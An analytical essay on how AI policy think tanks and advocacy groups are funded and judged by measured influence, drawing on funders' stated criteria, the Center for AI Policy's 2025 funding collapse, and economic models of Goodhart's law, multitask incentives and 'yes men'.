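# What happens to AI policy research when its funding depends on measured influence

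## What does it mean to fund an AI policy organization on its influence?

AI policy organizations are think tanks, research institutes and advocacy groups that try to shape how governments and companies govern artificial intelligence. They depend largely on grants, so every few years they have to convince a funder that the last grant was well spent. They usually do this by pointing to signs of influence, such as a government report that cites their work, officials who asked for a briefing, or a recommendation that appeared in a law. One worry is that this steers researchers toward proposals that officials and AI companies already like. An opposite complaint is that funders ask for so little evidence that an organization can carry on for years without having any effect.

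The European AI & Society Fund's *What we learned from our renewals process* describes one round of such decisions. The fund, which supports public-interest groups working on AI in Europe, had money for about two-thirds of its grantees. It scored applications on five weighted criteria and showed applicants the list beforehand. Of the 21 points, 4 were for "significant impact" so far, allowing for where the group started and how much money it got, and 5 were for the ability to affect the future of AI in Europe. The other 12 were for financial need, a distinctive role in the field and a willingness to work with others. The fund renewed 21 grants, totaling just over €2 million. In a later round, described in *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations*, it compared 24 proposals, renewed 14 and ended its support for 10.

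A small digital-rights group applying for a grant may have to say what its last grant achieved. Its answer might resemble those that grantees gave in an earlier exercise, which the European AI & Society Fund (2023) summarized. Those grantees had hired AI analysts and technology fellows, written briefings and policy papers, paid for press work and followed EU legislation. A funder can check whether a group did these things, but not whether its policy papers were right, at least not by the application deadline.

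### What these organizations do, and why nobody can grade the advice

GovAI, a research institute with its main office in London, is a fairly typical example, though a large one. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), GovAI publishes research, trains people through fellowships, and advises both governments and the companies that build the most capable AI models. One of its directors served as a vice-chair in drafting the EU's code of practice for such models. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost double the year before. The money came from Coefficient Giving (the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy and individual donors on giving platforms. Longview mainly recommends grants to wealthy donors, according to a digest of AI safety funders by the funding platform Manifund, so the person who assesses an organization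 is often not the person who pays for it. Governments and companies also fund some organizations. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, gets most of its money from grants and donations, but its *Support us* page also lists Google and the UK's science and technology ministry as sources of income.

One of GovAI's 2025 reports shows why the advice is so hard to grade. Its author, Luca Righetti, asked what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack with it. The yearly probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Suppose those conditions came about and, ten years later, a government wanted to check the higher figure. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is about 90% at 1.0% a year and about 98.5% at 0.15%. Because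 that outcome is likely at either rate, the government would learn almost nothing from it. If the government had acted on the warning, the outcome would be even harder to interpret, because the precautions might have prevented an epidemic or might have made no difference.

Some advice is easier to check. Another GovAI report estimated that a 100-megawatt data center would cost about the same in the United Arab Emirates as in the United States. That estimate can be compared with actual costs when someone builds one. For rare or unprecedented events, the closest thing to a direct test is other experts' opinions. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) reviewed the bioterrorism report and arrived at similar middle estimates, all with high uncertainty. Their agreement is useful, but they all faced the same lack of data. A funder who cannot observe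 whether advice is correct will look for an observable proxy, and influence is the most readily available one.

### Outputs, influence and impact

People in this business use "impact" for almost anything. A more careful vocabulary comes from Todd Moss's *What is Think Tank impact?*. Moss is a former US State Department official who runs an energy think tank, the Energy for Growth Hub, and he divides the work into six steps. An invented AI case, a group that wants companies to report serious AI incidents, makes them easier to follow:

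1. **Inputs:** the group raises money and hires two researchers.
2. **Outputs:** it publishes a report and holds a workshop.
3. **Influence:** the staff of a legislative committee use the report and ask for a briefing.
4. **Impact:** the legislature passes a reporting duty, and the group can trace its own part in that.
5. **Results:** a regulator hears of incidents that it would otherwise have missed.
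6. **Ultimate goal:** AI systems harm fewer people.

If the reporting duty was a bad idea, the group can get through the first four steps before anyone finds out. The mistake would show up in the results and the ultimate goal, the steps where Moss finds it hardest to say who caused what.

Moss is also wary of counting lower-level measures such as meetings. A hundred meetings may matter less than one phone call to the right person, and he says putting numbers on influence can "create weird incentives". His organization worked with others for years to end the World Bank's ban on funding nuclear power, with no reports or public events. In the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *How to shape policy from outside government*, an interview for people entering technology policy, he says most of his policy work consists of one- and two-page memos to a single official, which never become public.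 If he is right, a count of visible influence will miss much of the influence that policy work has.

Organizations still count signs of influence, and the three that matter most for AI policy are citations in policy documents, briefings to decision-makers and adopted recommendations. The *Impact Report 2025* from the Gradient Institute, an Australian AI research group, lists figures for its policy influence. The group contributed to 80% of the Australian government's AI guides for industry, took part in 12 advisory boards and working groups, and made 4 government submissions. Moss would classify an adopted recommendation as impact, one step above the other two signs. It still belongs with them as measured influence, because it shows that advice reached somebody with power, not whether the advice was sound.

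Think tanks themselves don't seem to have much faith in these measures. Bressan and Hoxtell (2023), in *Whose Bright Idea Was That?*, interviewed think tank staff around the world about how they assess their work. Nobody claimed to have a system that was useful in every case, and most doubted at least some of the metrics their own organization tracked. The organizations tracked these metrics partly because funders demanded them.

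### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The standard warning about measures of this kind comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly. They thought they could manage the quantity of money, so each bank set a target for a monetary aggregate (one way of adding up the cash and deposits in an economy). They chose the aggregate that had moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown was worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls telling a conference in Sydney in 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

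Steele (1999) stresses in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that these regularities can be real and still depend on the institutions of the period in which economists observed them. When the institutions change, for example because a target is announced, people behave differently. Goodhart describes two ways this happens. Those who have to meet the target adjust their behaviour to meet it. The authorities who set the target also want to report success, and may ignore manipulation of the figure. This second route seems underrated in grantmaking, since a program officer who recommended a grant presumably hopes that the renewal file will look good.

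Goodhart meant the remark as a joke and says that it rested on limited observation. It has since been applied well beyond monetary policy, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several failures that share the name. Most people now know it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Parker's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* traces the sentence to Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the audit of British universities. Her version is catchier than Goodhart's and also stronger. Goodhart said only that a regularity tends to collapse under pressure, so a measure could get worse and still be better than nothing.

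The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to a related conclusion in the 1970s, from evaluating social programs. Campbell's law holds that the more weight decision-makers put on a number, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to track. In an experiment in Texarkana, contractors taught disadvantaged pupils and were paid according to the pupils' gains in test scores. Part of what they taught was the answers to questions on the final test. In an employment office that rated staff by how many people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the clients who were easiest to place. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

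Goodhart's law describes a loss of information, because the indicator stops tracking what it used to track. Campbell's law also covers harm to the work itself, as when the Texarkana pupils missed lessons they needed. For a think tank, the loss of information would mean that a funder could no longer learn much about its standing with officials from its citation count. Its work would suffer if it chose easy recommendations, as the employment office chose easy clients.

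### What a grant asks for

How much pressure a grantee feels depends on the terms of its funding, which funders describe in their own vocabulary. A *theory of change* states the steps by which an activity is supposed to lead to a result. Moss's ladder would be one if its blanks were filled in. Bressan and Hoxtell found that most think tanks have a clear theory of change, but that funders frequently push them toward simple, linear versions that leave out other actors. A *results framework* is a table of objectives, indicators and targets, based on those steps, against which the grantee reports. For the incident-reporting group, one row might have the objective "companies disclose serious incidents", the indicator "legislatures that adopt a reporting duty", and the target "two by 2028".

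*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organization. It can differ greatly from the number of successes, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose officials are 90% likely to adopt a popular proposal anyway, and 95% likely if a think tank argues for it. An unpopular proposal has a 5% chance without the think tank and a 20% chance with it. The think tank adds three times as much to the unpopular proposal's chances, 15 percentage points compared with 5. But the unpopular proposal will still fail four times out of five, while the popular one will nearly always appear in the annual report as a win. These figures don't measure whether either proposal was good, and if a proposal was bad, a larger contribution did more damage.

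*Project funding* pays for specified outputs, while *core funding* (also "general support" or "unrestricted funding") pays for the organization as a whole. *Think Tanks and Impact*, from On Think Tanks, a group that studies the sector, links core funding to long staff contracts and more inventive work. Think tanks with small budgets and project funding spend more of their time looking for the next grant. One think tank employee complained of having "time for everything but to think".

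Core funding frees an organization from short-term targets, but its income still depends partly on measured influence because the grant has to be renewed. Open Philanthropy recommended $38.92 million over three years in general support for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. When CSET announced an enlarged grant from the same funder, its director praised funding that did not tie researchers to short-term deliverables. In the same announcement, CSET described the money as a vote of confidence in its work and "its policy outcomes", and listed citations by the White House and a Senate committee, as well as former staff now in government.

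US tax law also distinguishes organizations by how much they may lobby and campaign. Donors to an ordinary charity, or 501(c)(3), can take a tax deduction. The charity may do as much research and education as it likes, but it may lobby only within limits and must stay out of election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) advocacy group may lobby without limit for its cause and do some campaigning, but its donors generally get no deduction. A charity will therefore probably report citations and briefings, while a 501(c)(4) will probably report the bills it helped to pass or stop.

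### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who worry about measured influence tend to make several claims at once. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) separates the problem of choosing a metric close to the real goal from the problem of stopping people from gaming it. For AI policy research, gaming should be divided further, because it can change the numbers or the research.

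One claim is that influence is a poor proxy for correctness. This could be true even if funders ignored citation counts. Officials may cite whatever supports a decision they have already made, or whatever arrived when they needed it. Or they may be decent judges who ignore shoddy work, in which case a citation is some evidence of quality. Researchers could test the claim by comparing influence with independent judgments of quality.

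A separate claim, Goodhart's, is that rewarding measured influence makes the measure less reliable. An organization can raise its numbers without changing its research by hiring someone to log mentions, joining more advisory boards, or claiming a larger share of the credit for a law that thirty groups supported. This wastes effort and misleads funders, but it does not bias the advice that governments receive.

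The most serious claim is that rewarding influence changes what gets written, because researchers drop conclusions that officials would dislike or avoid the questions altogether. This can happen even if no researcher changes what they write, if funders renew grants to agreeable organizations and let awkward ones close. Yet a change in what gets written is not always a loss. After working in government, where he never saw a regression table, Moss switched from statistical papers to short memos. No funder's metric made him do it, and the memos probably served his readers better. Evidence that influence-seeking researchers write differently therefore does not establish harm without evidence that their analysis also got worse.

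## How far does measured influence decide who gets AI policy money?

Measured influence can distort research only to the extent that funders reward it. The philanthropies that fund much of AI policy work mostly rely on staff who read applications, ask people they trust, and judge applicants' competence and achievements, rather than counting citations or briefings. Influence affects those judgments, sometimes heavily, but the funders publish few reasons for individual decisions, so it is hard to estimate how much it matters.

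### What funders say they look for

Coefficient Giving is the largest of these funders. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts its giving across all causes at more than $1 billion in 2025. Its latest open call for AI governance work closed in January 2026, and it had not decided when to hold another. The call's *Request for Proposals* lists six main considerations, which staff weigh "holistically" and not by points: whether the project has a plausible theory of change for reducing catastrophic risks from AI, whether the applicant has a good track record, whether the applicant has good strategic judgment, whether the applicant has thought about what could go wrong, whether the budget is reasonable, and whether the grant is a suitable size.

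This list doesn't include citations, briefings or adopted recommendations. They can still count as part of the track record, which Coefficient Giving describes as a history of managing similar projects successfully, or other signs of promise. A think tank would struggle to show that its last project succeeded without pointing to someone who used it. First grants typically run for one or two years at $200,000 to $2 million a year. The funder considers another, possibly larger grant once it has more evidence of success, which will probably consist largely of influence and other experts' opinions.

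Coefficient Giving holds applicants for general support to a higher standard, and expects a group's future plans to stay close to its earlier successes. This seems to encourage caution more than any citation count would. But the same call invites research arguing that a current policy proposal would be unfeasible or unwise, and the funder expects many strong applicants to disagree with its staff.

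Longview's *Grantmaking* describes a more quantitative process. Before recommending a grant, Longview's staff ask what would happen without it and how similar work has gone in the past. They then give donors a written case for the grant that includes the best argument against it and numerical predictions of its main outcomes. At later check-ins, they compare the grant's performance with what they expected. If Longview had told donors that a group had a 40% chance of getting an amendment into a bill, it would presumably judge the group partly by whether the amendment got in.

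Coefficient Giving had a similar practice when it was still Open Philanthropy. Its *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* includes questions about how staff expect the grant to go. It is unclear whether grantees of either funder see such predictions. Longview sends the reports on its private funds to donors and does not publish them, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, a fundraising post for its Emerging Challenges Fund. Grantees can't aim for a target they don't know about, but they could still lose their renewal by missing it.

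Longview also wants grantmakers who have their own views on policy. In its job advertisement *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, Longview asks for someone to work out what good US AI policy looks like and fund work on it. Such a grantmaker can back a proposal that officials dislike. But applicants then have to persuade the grantmaker instead, and a good proposal that the grantmaker thinks is wrong may never get any money.

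The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund whose grants include stipends for independent researchers, does use scores. One fund manager examines each application and rates it from -5 to +5. Other managers may add their own ratings, and the fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold. The threshold was historically between 2.0 and 2.5, but had risen to 2.9 by 2023. An application with ratings of 4, 3 and 1 averages about 2.7, so it would have passed under the old threshold but not the new one.

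Each of these scores records a manager's overall opinion, so they are less formal than they look. One manager told a rejected applicant in 2025 that the fund had no universal criteria because it deliberately brings together people with different principles. Instead, the Long-Term Future Fund gives applicants examples in *The Grant Decision Boundary*, which lists fictionalized versions of grants it narrowly accepted or rejected.

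The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund), an offshoot of that fund, says in *Our grantmaking process* that it will consider backing a niche policy proposal that governments might ignore completely, because the proposal might also have a very large effect. The fund still hopes for influence, but funding proposals for a small chance of future influence favours different work than judging them by past influence would.

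### A dozen evaluators and no common standard

The Survival and Flourishing Fund organizes evaluators, whom it calls recommenders, to guide the giving of the investor Jaan Tallinn, and makes no grants itself. Each recommender estimates how valuable extra money would be to each applicant, and revises the estimates after talking with the others. Tallinn decides how far to defer to each of them. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* reports that twelve recommenders in three tracks took part in 2025, and that their round produced recommendations worth $34.33 million. The results for six AI policy organizations, in thousands of dollars, differ a good deal by track. The "average" column comes from a simulated recommender that gives all the real ones equal influence.

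| Organization | Main track | Freedom track | Fairness track | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 958 | 584 | 0 | 93 | 1,635 |
| GovAI | 0 | 7 | 318 | 431 | 756 |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 34 | 538 | 0 | 0 | 572 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 527 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 565 |
| Encode | 12 | 504 | 0 | 0 | 516 |
| The Future Society | 0 | 336 | 0 | 0 | 336 |

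Recommenders estimate the value of *additional* money rather than grading each organization. That value normally falls as an organization gets more from elsewhere, so a zero may partly reflect funding from another track. Even so, a common measure of influence is unlikely to have produced this table. The Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that results vary with who reviews them, and encourages unsuccessful applicants to try again with different reviewers.

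The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, and its rules for that year require recommenders only to skim each eligible application. They probably rely a good deal on what they have already heard about an organization. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) recalls struggling to find worthy applications when he first served as a recommender in 2021. By 2025 there were more high-quality applications than the fund could fully support. In a crowded round, a reputation for having changed something in Washington could determine which of two groups with equally good research gets funded.

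### The Center for AI Policy

Most of what outsiders know about funding refusals comes from the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group that ran out of money in 2025. It began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. CAIP said at its launch that its first money had come from the Lightspeed Grants program and private donors. Its first chief executive, Thomas Larsen, left in spring 2024, and Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer who had joined to work on legislation, took over as director.

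CAIP wanted Congress to pass a demanding law. Its model bill, published in April 2024 and revised a year later, would require private audits of the most advanced AI systems. A small new federal office would check the audits and could block a system's release if it found them inadequate. The bill also covered legal liability for catastrophes, reporting on large purchases of AI chips, and emergency powers. CAIP did not ask for a pause in AI development, because congressional staff tended to end the meeting when it raised the idea, whereas they invited it back when it asked for mandatory audits.

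In less than two years, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) held 406 meetings with congressional staff and 20 events, and appeared in 46 pieces of press coverage. Three congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, though none of those bills passed. CAIP endorsed about a dozen other bills, and was the only listed endorser of one that would have spent $5 million on know-your-customer procedures for companies that sell synthetic DNA. In its Manifund appeal, *Support CAIP's Advocacy Work in 2025*, CAIP named a model bill as its biggest accomplishment.

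CAIP's work cost the movement about $2 million, by Green-Lowe's figure. That comes to about $4,900 per congressional meeting, or nearly $670,000 per edited bill. Neither figure is a real price, since the same money also paid for everything else CAIP did. But the choice of measure matters, because the group looks busy and fairly cheap when judged by meetings and expensive when judged by edited bills.

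CAIP raised money easily at first. In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe estimated that finding a new employee took 80 hours, while raising a year's salary for them took one hour. CAIP had little influence to report then, so these donors can't have been paying for much more than the people and the plan. In 2025 its funding fell by more than half. It had grown to ten staff and needed at least $1.6 million a year, but by May it had about $150,000 in reserve.

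### What the refusals said

Green-Lowe published the funders' replies that summer. Open Philanthropy's letter was the most informative, though it contained no scores or benchmarks. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's thinking on policy and acknowledged its progress with policymakers. But it concluded that CAIP's counterfactual impact did not clear an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups, for which donors' money is scarce, partly because of their less favorable tax treatment. It also doubted CAIP's political skills, and found its lobbying record better than it had first thought but still not strong enough.

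A funder with no formula still turned down an organization partly because of its record of influence, which is the clearest evidence that influence counts in these decisions. But the organization was a lobbying group, whose job is mostly political skill. Doubts about political skill might matter less to a funder considering a research institute.

Other funders gave less detailed replies. Longview wrote that CAIP was doing good work but that its donors could not fund all the promising opportunities in AI policy. Macroscopic Ventures, a smaller funder, gave no reasons. Some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders thought that other organizations had brought about more policy change that would not have happened otherwise, though they didn't name the changes. One recommender said he was no Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people who were. The fund had supported CAIP earlier,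 so it had changed its mind about CAIP rather than objecting to lobbying in general.

Deferring to insiders is also a form of measurement, and possibly not a good one. A recommender who asks people in Washington about a group learns their opinion of it. Some of them will be good judges of whether the group gets results, but they may also rate it lower for asking for too much.

At least one major donor told Green-Lowe that it took a more systematic approach, in which it tried to estimate how much good a group's favoured laws would do if they passed, and then asked how close they had come to passing. Green-Lowe couldn't see why this counted against CAIP, whose proposals were less likely to pass than most but would do much more good if they did. The method is sensitive to small differences in the estimated chance of passing. Suppose a mandatory audit law would do 50 times as much good as a bill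 to fund voluntary standards, which has a 40% chance of passing. If the audit law has a 1% chance, its expected value is 25% higher than that of the standards bill. At 0.5%, it is almost 40% lower. Nobody can tell a 1% chance from a 0.5% chance in Congress, so the ranking would depend on the donor's general impression. The method also leaves out the group's own contribution, unless the donor estimates how far the bill would have got without the group.

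The Long-Term Future Fund sent CAIP a form rejection in 2024. A year later, one of the fund's managers told Green-Lowe he thought CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that might kill everyone. He feared that it had given up, or would give up, the clarity of its message in exchange for political influence. Green-Lowe denied this and sent him recent articles in which CAIP had been explicit about the risk of extinction. So at least this one grantmaker was watching for the kind of softened message that critics say funders reward.

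The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) laid off most of its staff and stopped most of its work in June 2025. It said that restarting would cost about $150,000 a month and that it would need at least six months' funding, or $900,000, in hand. It described what remained as a network for young advocates and a service reviewing draft laws.

Measured influence probably wasn't the funders' only reason. A former member of CAIP's policy team wrote that the group had lacked technical expertise, hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and that its staff had disagreed about direction. Several people familiar with the funding had told him that these failings mattered more than any general resistance to advocacy. Green-Lowe came to believe that funders had given far too much weight to Larsen's departure. Others suspected that funders' financial ties to AI companies played a part. If Green-Lowe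 is right about Larsen, the funders were judging people more than results, which was also how CAIP had first raised its money.

### What grantees report, and to whom

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has no reporting requirements of its own. It says that whoever pays out the money may set some, but that it generally does not track what grantees do afterwards. Longview's staff ask at each check-in whether the grant has made the world better and whether they would make it again, and they investigate afresh before any renewal. Neither funder publishes a table of indicators for grantees to fill in, but a group that has to tell Longview whether its grant has made the world better will probably mention its influence.

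AI policy organizations publish evidence of their influence. In its 2025 report, GovAI highlights its largest-ever cohort of year-long visitors and the alumni of its programs who went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. It plans to expand its presence in Washington and move into new research areas to help decision-makers in more ways. In the summary on its website, GovAI calls 2025 its most productive research year yet. The emphasis on careers makes sense for an institute that trains people, and career outcomes are harder to inflate than a count of meetings.

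The AI Policy Institute, which polls Americans about AI, writes more like an advocate. In an appeal for its $3.87 million core budget for 2026, it says it has taken its polling directly to senior policymakers in both parties, who received it well. It lists coverage by NBC News, Politico and the Associated Press, and an op-ed that a colleague co-wrote for the New York Post. About 55% of the budget would pay for core staff, and about a quarter for polling, research and events. The Gradient Institute relies more on numbers than either organization, counting its advisory boards and government submissions.

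CAIP's figures were at least as impressive as these. If funders paid by the meeting or the press mention, an organization with 406 meetings and 46 pieces of coverage should have done well. Funders apparently considered whether the meetings had changed anything, not just how many there were. This helps prevent the easiest kind of gaming, since another hundred meetings would not have answered Open Philanthropy's doubts. It does less to keep organizations from changing what they propose, because a group that wants to show it changed something has a reason to ask for things it can get.

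Organizations publish such figures even though the big funders aren't very interested in them, partly because they also have to persuade other donors, who know them less well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has strengthened this incentive, probably without meaning to. In 2025 it began offering part of its support as matching pledges, which pay out only when an organization raises money elsewhere. The fund reported that $696,000 of the $756,000 it recommended for GovAI took this form. Applicants who accepted matching got a boost in the evaluation. A funder that doesn't track influence itself can therefore lead its grantees to seek money from donors who may want to see results.

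Grantees with flexible funding also talk about visibility. The European AI & Society Fund, which gives flexible long-term grants, quotes one grantee, Algorithm Audit, as saying the money had allowed it to hire full-time staff. The group called this essential for becoming more visible at the European level and for taking on larger projects, such as leading work on a Dutch technical standard.

### Funders who distrust metrics

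Like AI funders, funders in other fields often prefer judgment to indicators. On Think Tanks' *The never-ending impact discussion* (2025) draws on interviews with several funders of a single think tank, followed by conversations with other funders and think tank leaders. It sorts the funders into two broad types.

Funders described as political philanthropists start from shared principles and then choose people to back. One interviewee described grantmaking as 90% relationship building. These funders put much more effort into assessing an organization before a grant than into checking on it afterwards, when they keep up with it mainly through calls and visits. Some distrust preset metrics, such as article readership or video views, because they consider them hard to verify and likely to produce bad results. They may even see a project's change of course as a good sign that the grantee has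 learned something.

Technocratic funders, mostly government aid agencies, international bodies and the more bureaucratic foundations, want indicators and written reports. They expect a think tank to show a plausible link between its work and some real change. They often have little choice. One interviewee's agency had its own impact framework and indicators to meet, and had to report on them to a ministry. The researchers also found that individual program officers often knew change was unpredictable, but their institutions still demanded predefined outcomes.

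The main AI funders resemble the first type in how they decide, although Longview's numerical forecasts would suit the second. The comparison is limited because the interviews were anonymous and were not specifically about AI. They do suggest that giving money without a scoring table, as Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund do, is common and not peculiar to AI safety.

Grantees also aren't free to write what they like. On Think Tanks warns that political philanthropists expect strong ideological agreement, which can compromise a think tank's intellectual independence, whereas technocratic funders care less about ideology. Coefficient Giving tells applicants that familiarity with the outlook behind its AI grants will probably improve their odds. An AI policy researcher may therefore feel more pressure to agree with a grantmaker about catastrophic risk than with a senator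 about what is feasible. Whether this pressure is bad depends on whether the grantmaker is right, and citation counts wouldn't show that either.

### How strong is the incentive?

Most AI policy organizations probably have a moderate incentive to increase their measured influence. None of the four main funders described here promises money for a citation or a meeting, so one more of either is worth very little, but a reputation for getting things done may help an organization get its grant renewed. The pressure is likely to be strongest on lobbying groups like CAIP, which exist to change laws. A research institute with several funders has more ways to impress them, such as the quality of its work and the people it trains.

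The way funders divide their money also suggests that the incentive to show measurable influence is not very strong. Green-Lowe estimated that US AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate. His former colleague guessed that about 2.5% of spending on AI safety went to direct advocacy, but considered anything from 1% to 15% plausible because many grants never become public. Funders who mainly wanted laws they could point to would probably spend more on advocacy. Tax rules explain part of the imbalance, because many foundations and donor-advised funds cannot easily give to lobbying groups, but they don't explain why so much of the remaining money goes to research whose effect on policy is hard to trace.

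This is thin evidence for a whole field. The detailed refusals come from one disappointed applicant, who was arguing that funders should publish scoring criteria and use more numbers. He seems to have been careful, since he printed the final letter from Open Philanthropy in full and gave the five largest institutional funders a week to correct his facts. Others had similar complaints. Apart Research, an AI safety group, regretted how little feedback it had received from Open Philanthropy, and a director at the Brookings Institution said the funder had rejected his project without a detailed explanation. But we can't tell from these complaints how much influence counted in funding decisions.

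Rejection letters are also a poor guide to a funder's reasoning, because they tend to be polite and funders have good reason not to put serious criticism in writing. The internal case for a successful grant would be better evidence, especially for a renewal, where staff have to explain to colleagues or donors why a group deserves more money. Longview writes such cases for its donors and includes predictions. Comparing those predictions with its renewal decisions would show how often groups that missed their policy goals kept their funding.

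## How could rewarding influence change what researchers say?

Even a moderate reward for influence could change what AI policy organizations publish without anyone lying. Researchers might spend less time on analysis, shade their conclusions toward what officials already believe, or keep quiet about findings that would make them look extreme. Publications could also change without any researcher behaving differently, if funders keep agreeable organizations going and let the others close. Economists and scholars of science have built formal models of these processes in other settings, such as house building, newspapers and laboratory science. These models can show that a distortion is possible and what it depends on, but not how large it is in AI policy.

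### Moving effort to what the funder can see

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employers who want several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and argued that a fixed salary would work better. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right even if the tests are accurate and teachers respond strongly to money.

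In their simplest case, a homeowner hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no bonus for speed, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The proof needs three assumptions:

- Time spent on speed comes at the expense of attention to detail.
- A job without any attention to detail is worth nothing.
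- The builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and will divide it however the homeowner likes.

An AI policy researcher might be in a similar position. Suppose she is content to work 40 hours a week for her salary, and spends 25 of them on analysis and 15 on briefing officials because that is what her funder wants. The funder then offers a small bonus for each briefing. An hour of either task is equally tiring, but only briefings earn her extra money, so she moves all 25 hours of analysis into briefings. She gives many more briefings but has no new analysis to present in them.

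Real researchers wouldn't go that far, because most of them care which task they are doing. In a more general version of the model, a bonus for briefings is worth paying only if *B*₁ is greater than *kB*₂, where *B*₁ is the value of one more briefing, *B*₂ is the value of one more day of analysis, and *k* is the number of days of analysis that each extra briefing displaces. If a briefing displaces two days of analysis, and each day is worth more than half as much as the briefing, the funder should discourage briefings even though they are useful. But *k* can be negative when doing one task makes the other easier. A researcher may learn from briefing officials which questions those officials face, and then a reward for briefings would improve the analysis too.

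Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that employers should put easily measured tasks in separate jobs from the others, and tie pay closely to results only in the measurable jobs. They use similar reasoning to explain why a newspaper might pay a freelance writer by the word but a staff reporter a fixed salary. For AI policy, this would mean judging lobbyists by the progress of their bills and giving researchers core funding. It would work badly if *k* is negative, since the researchers would then learn less from officials.

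### Telling people what they already believe

The main AI funders rely more on staff judgment than on counts, which avoids some of this problem but creates another. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) showed that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when the supervisor evaluates them subjectively.

In his post *Why Yes Men*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a boss who hires an employee to estimate some quantity and has a rough estimate of his own. If nobody will ever learn the true figure, the boss can reward the employee only for coming close to his rough estimate. This works as long as the employee has no idea what the boss thinks, because an honest estimate of the quantity is then also her best guess at the boss's estimate. But if her research points to 30 and she has heard that the boss favors 10, a figure somewhere in between will earn her a larger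 reward than 30. She may even decide that finding out what the boss thinks is a better use of her time than doing the research.

Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to give up incentive pay in order to keep their workers honest. Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder should also get a fixed payment, but for a reason other than honesty, since he never misreports anything.

Hanson thinks the model doesn't explain why bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear, since a boss who wanted honest research would hide his opinion until the report came in. He suggests that these bosses have bosses of their own, who will think less of them if their subordinates disagree with them. A program officer who has to defend grants to a donor could be in the same position. One reader of Hanson's post doubted that yes-men were a widespread problem, because employees where the reader had worked were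 more likely to show off by disagreeing with management. The same may be true of many AI safety researchers, though it is easier to disagree with a manager than with the person who decides whether to renew their grants.

*"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 2000) shows that a well-designed contract can induce a worker both to make an effort and to report truthfully, so conformity isn't inevitable even in theory. Such a contract seems hard to reproduce in grantmaking, where funders rarely commit in advance to how they will judge a renewal.

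Researchers may also conform to the views of the officials they advise, because they need those officials' good opinion to have any influence to report. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, modeled this for news organizations. In their model, readers who are unsure how good a newspaper is reasonably think better of it when its reports match what they expected. Newspapers therefore slant their reports toward their readers' beliefs to look accurate, which can leave everyone, including the newspapers, worse off.

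A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect can be. An official is 80% sure that voluntary testing of AI models is adequate. She thinks a certain think tank is equally likely to be expert, in which case it is always right, or useless, in which case it is right half the time. If the think tank reports that voluntary testing is adequate, her confidence that it is expert should rise from 50% to 62%. If it reports the opposite, her confidence should fall to 29%. She can lower her confidence without being closed-minded, because the unwelcome report is evidence that the think tank is useless. Given her beliefs, an expert group had only a 20% chance of producing that report, while a useless one had a 50% chance.

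Now suppose the think tank is expert and knows that voluntary testing is inadequate. If the truth later comes out, an honest report will raise the official's confidence to 67%, while a false one will reduce it to zero. With these figures, honesty gives the think tank a better reputation on average only if the truth has more than about a one-in-three chance of coming out. This assumes that the official takes reports at face value. If she suspected that think tanks were flattering her, she would give them less credit for welcome reports, so they would gain less by writing such reports.

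In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, news outlets are less biased when readers get independent evidence about what is true. Competition between independently owned outlets can also reduce bias. In AI policy, readers will get independent evidence on some questions, such as the cost of a data center, but probably not on others, such as the risk of an AI-enabled epidemic.

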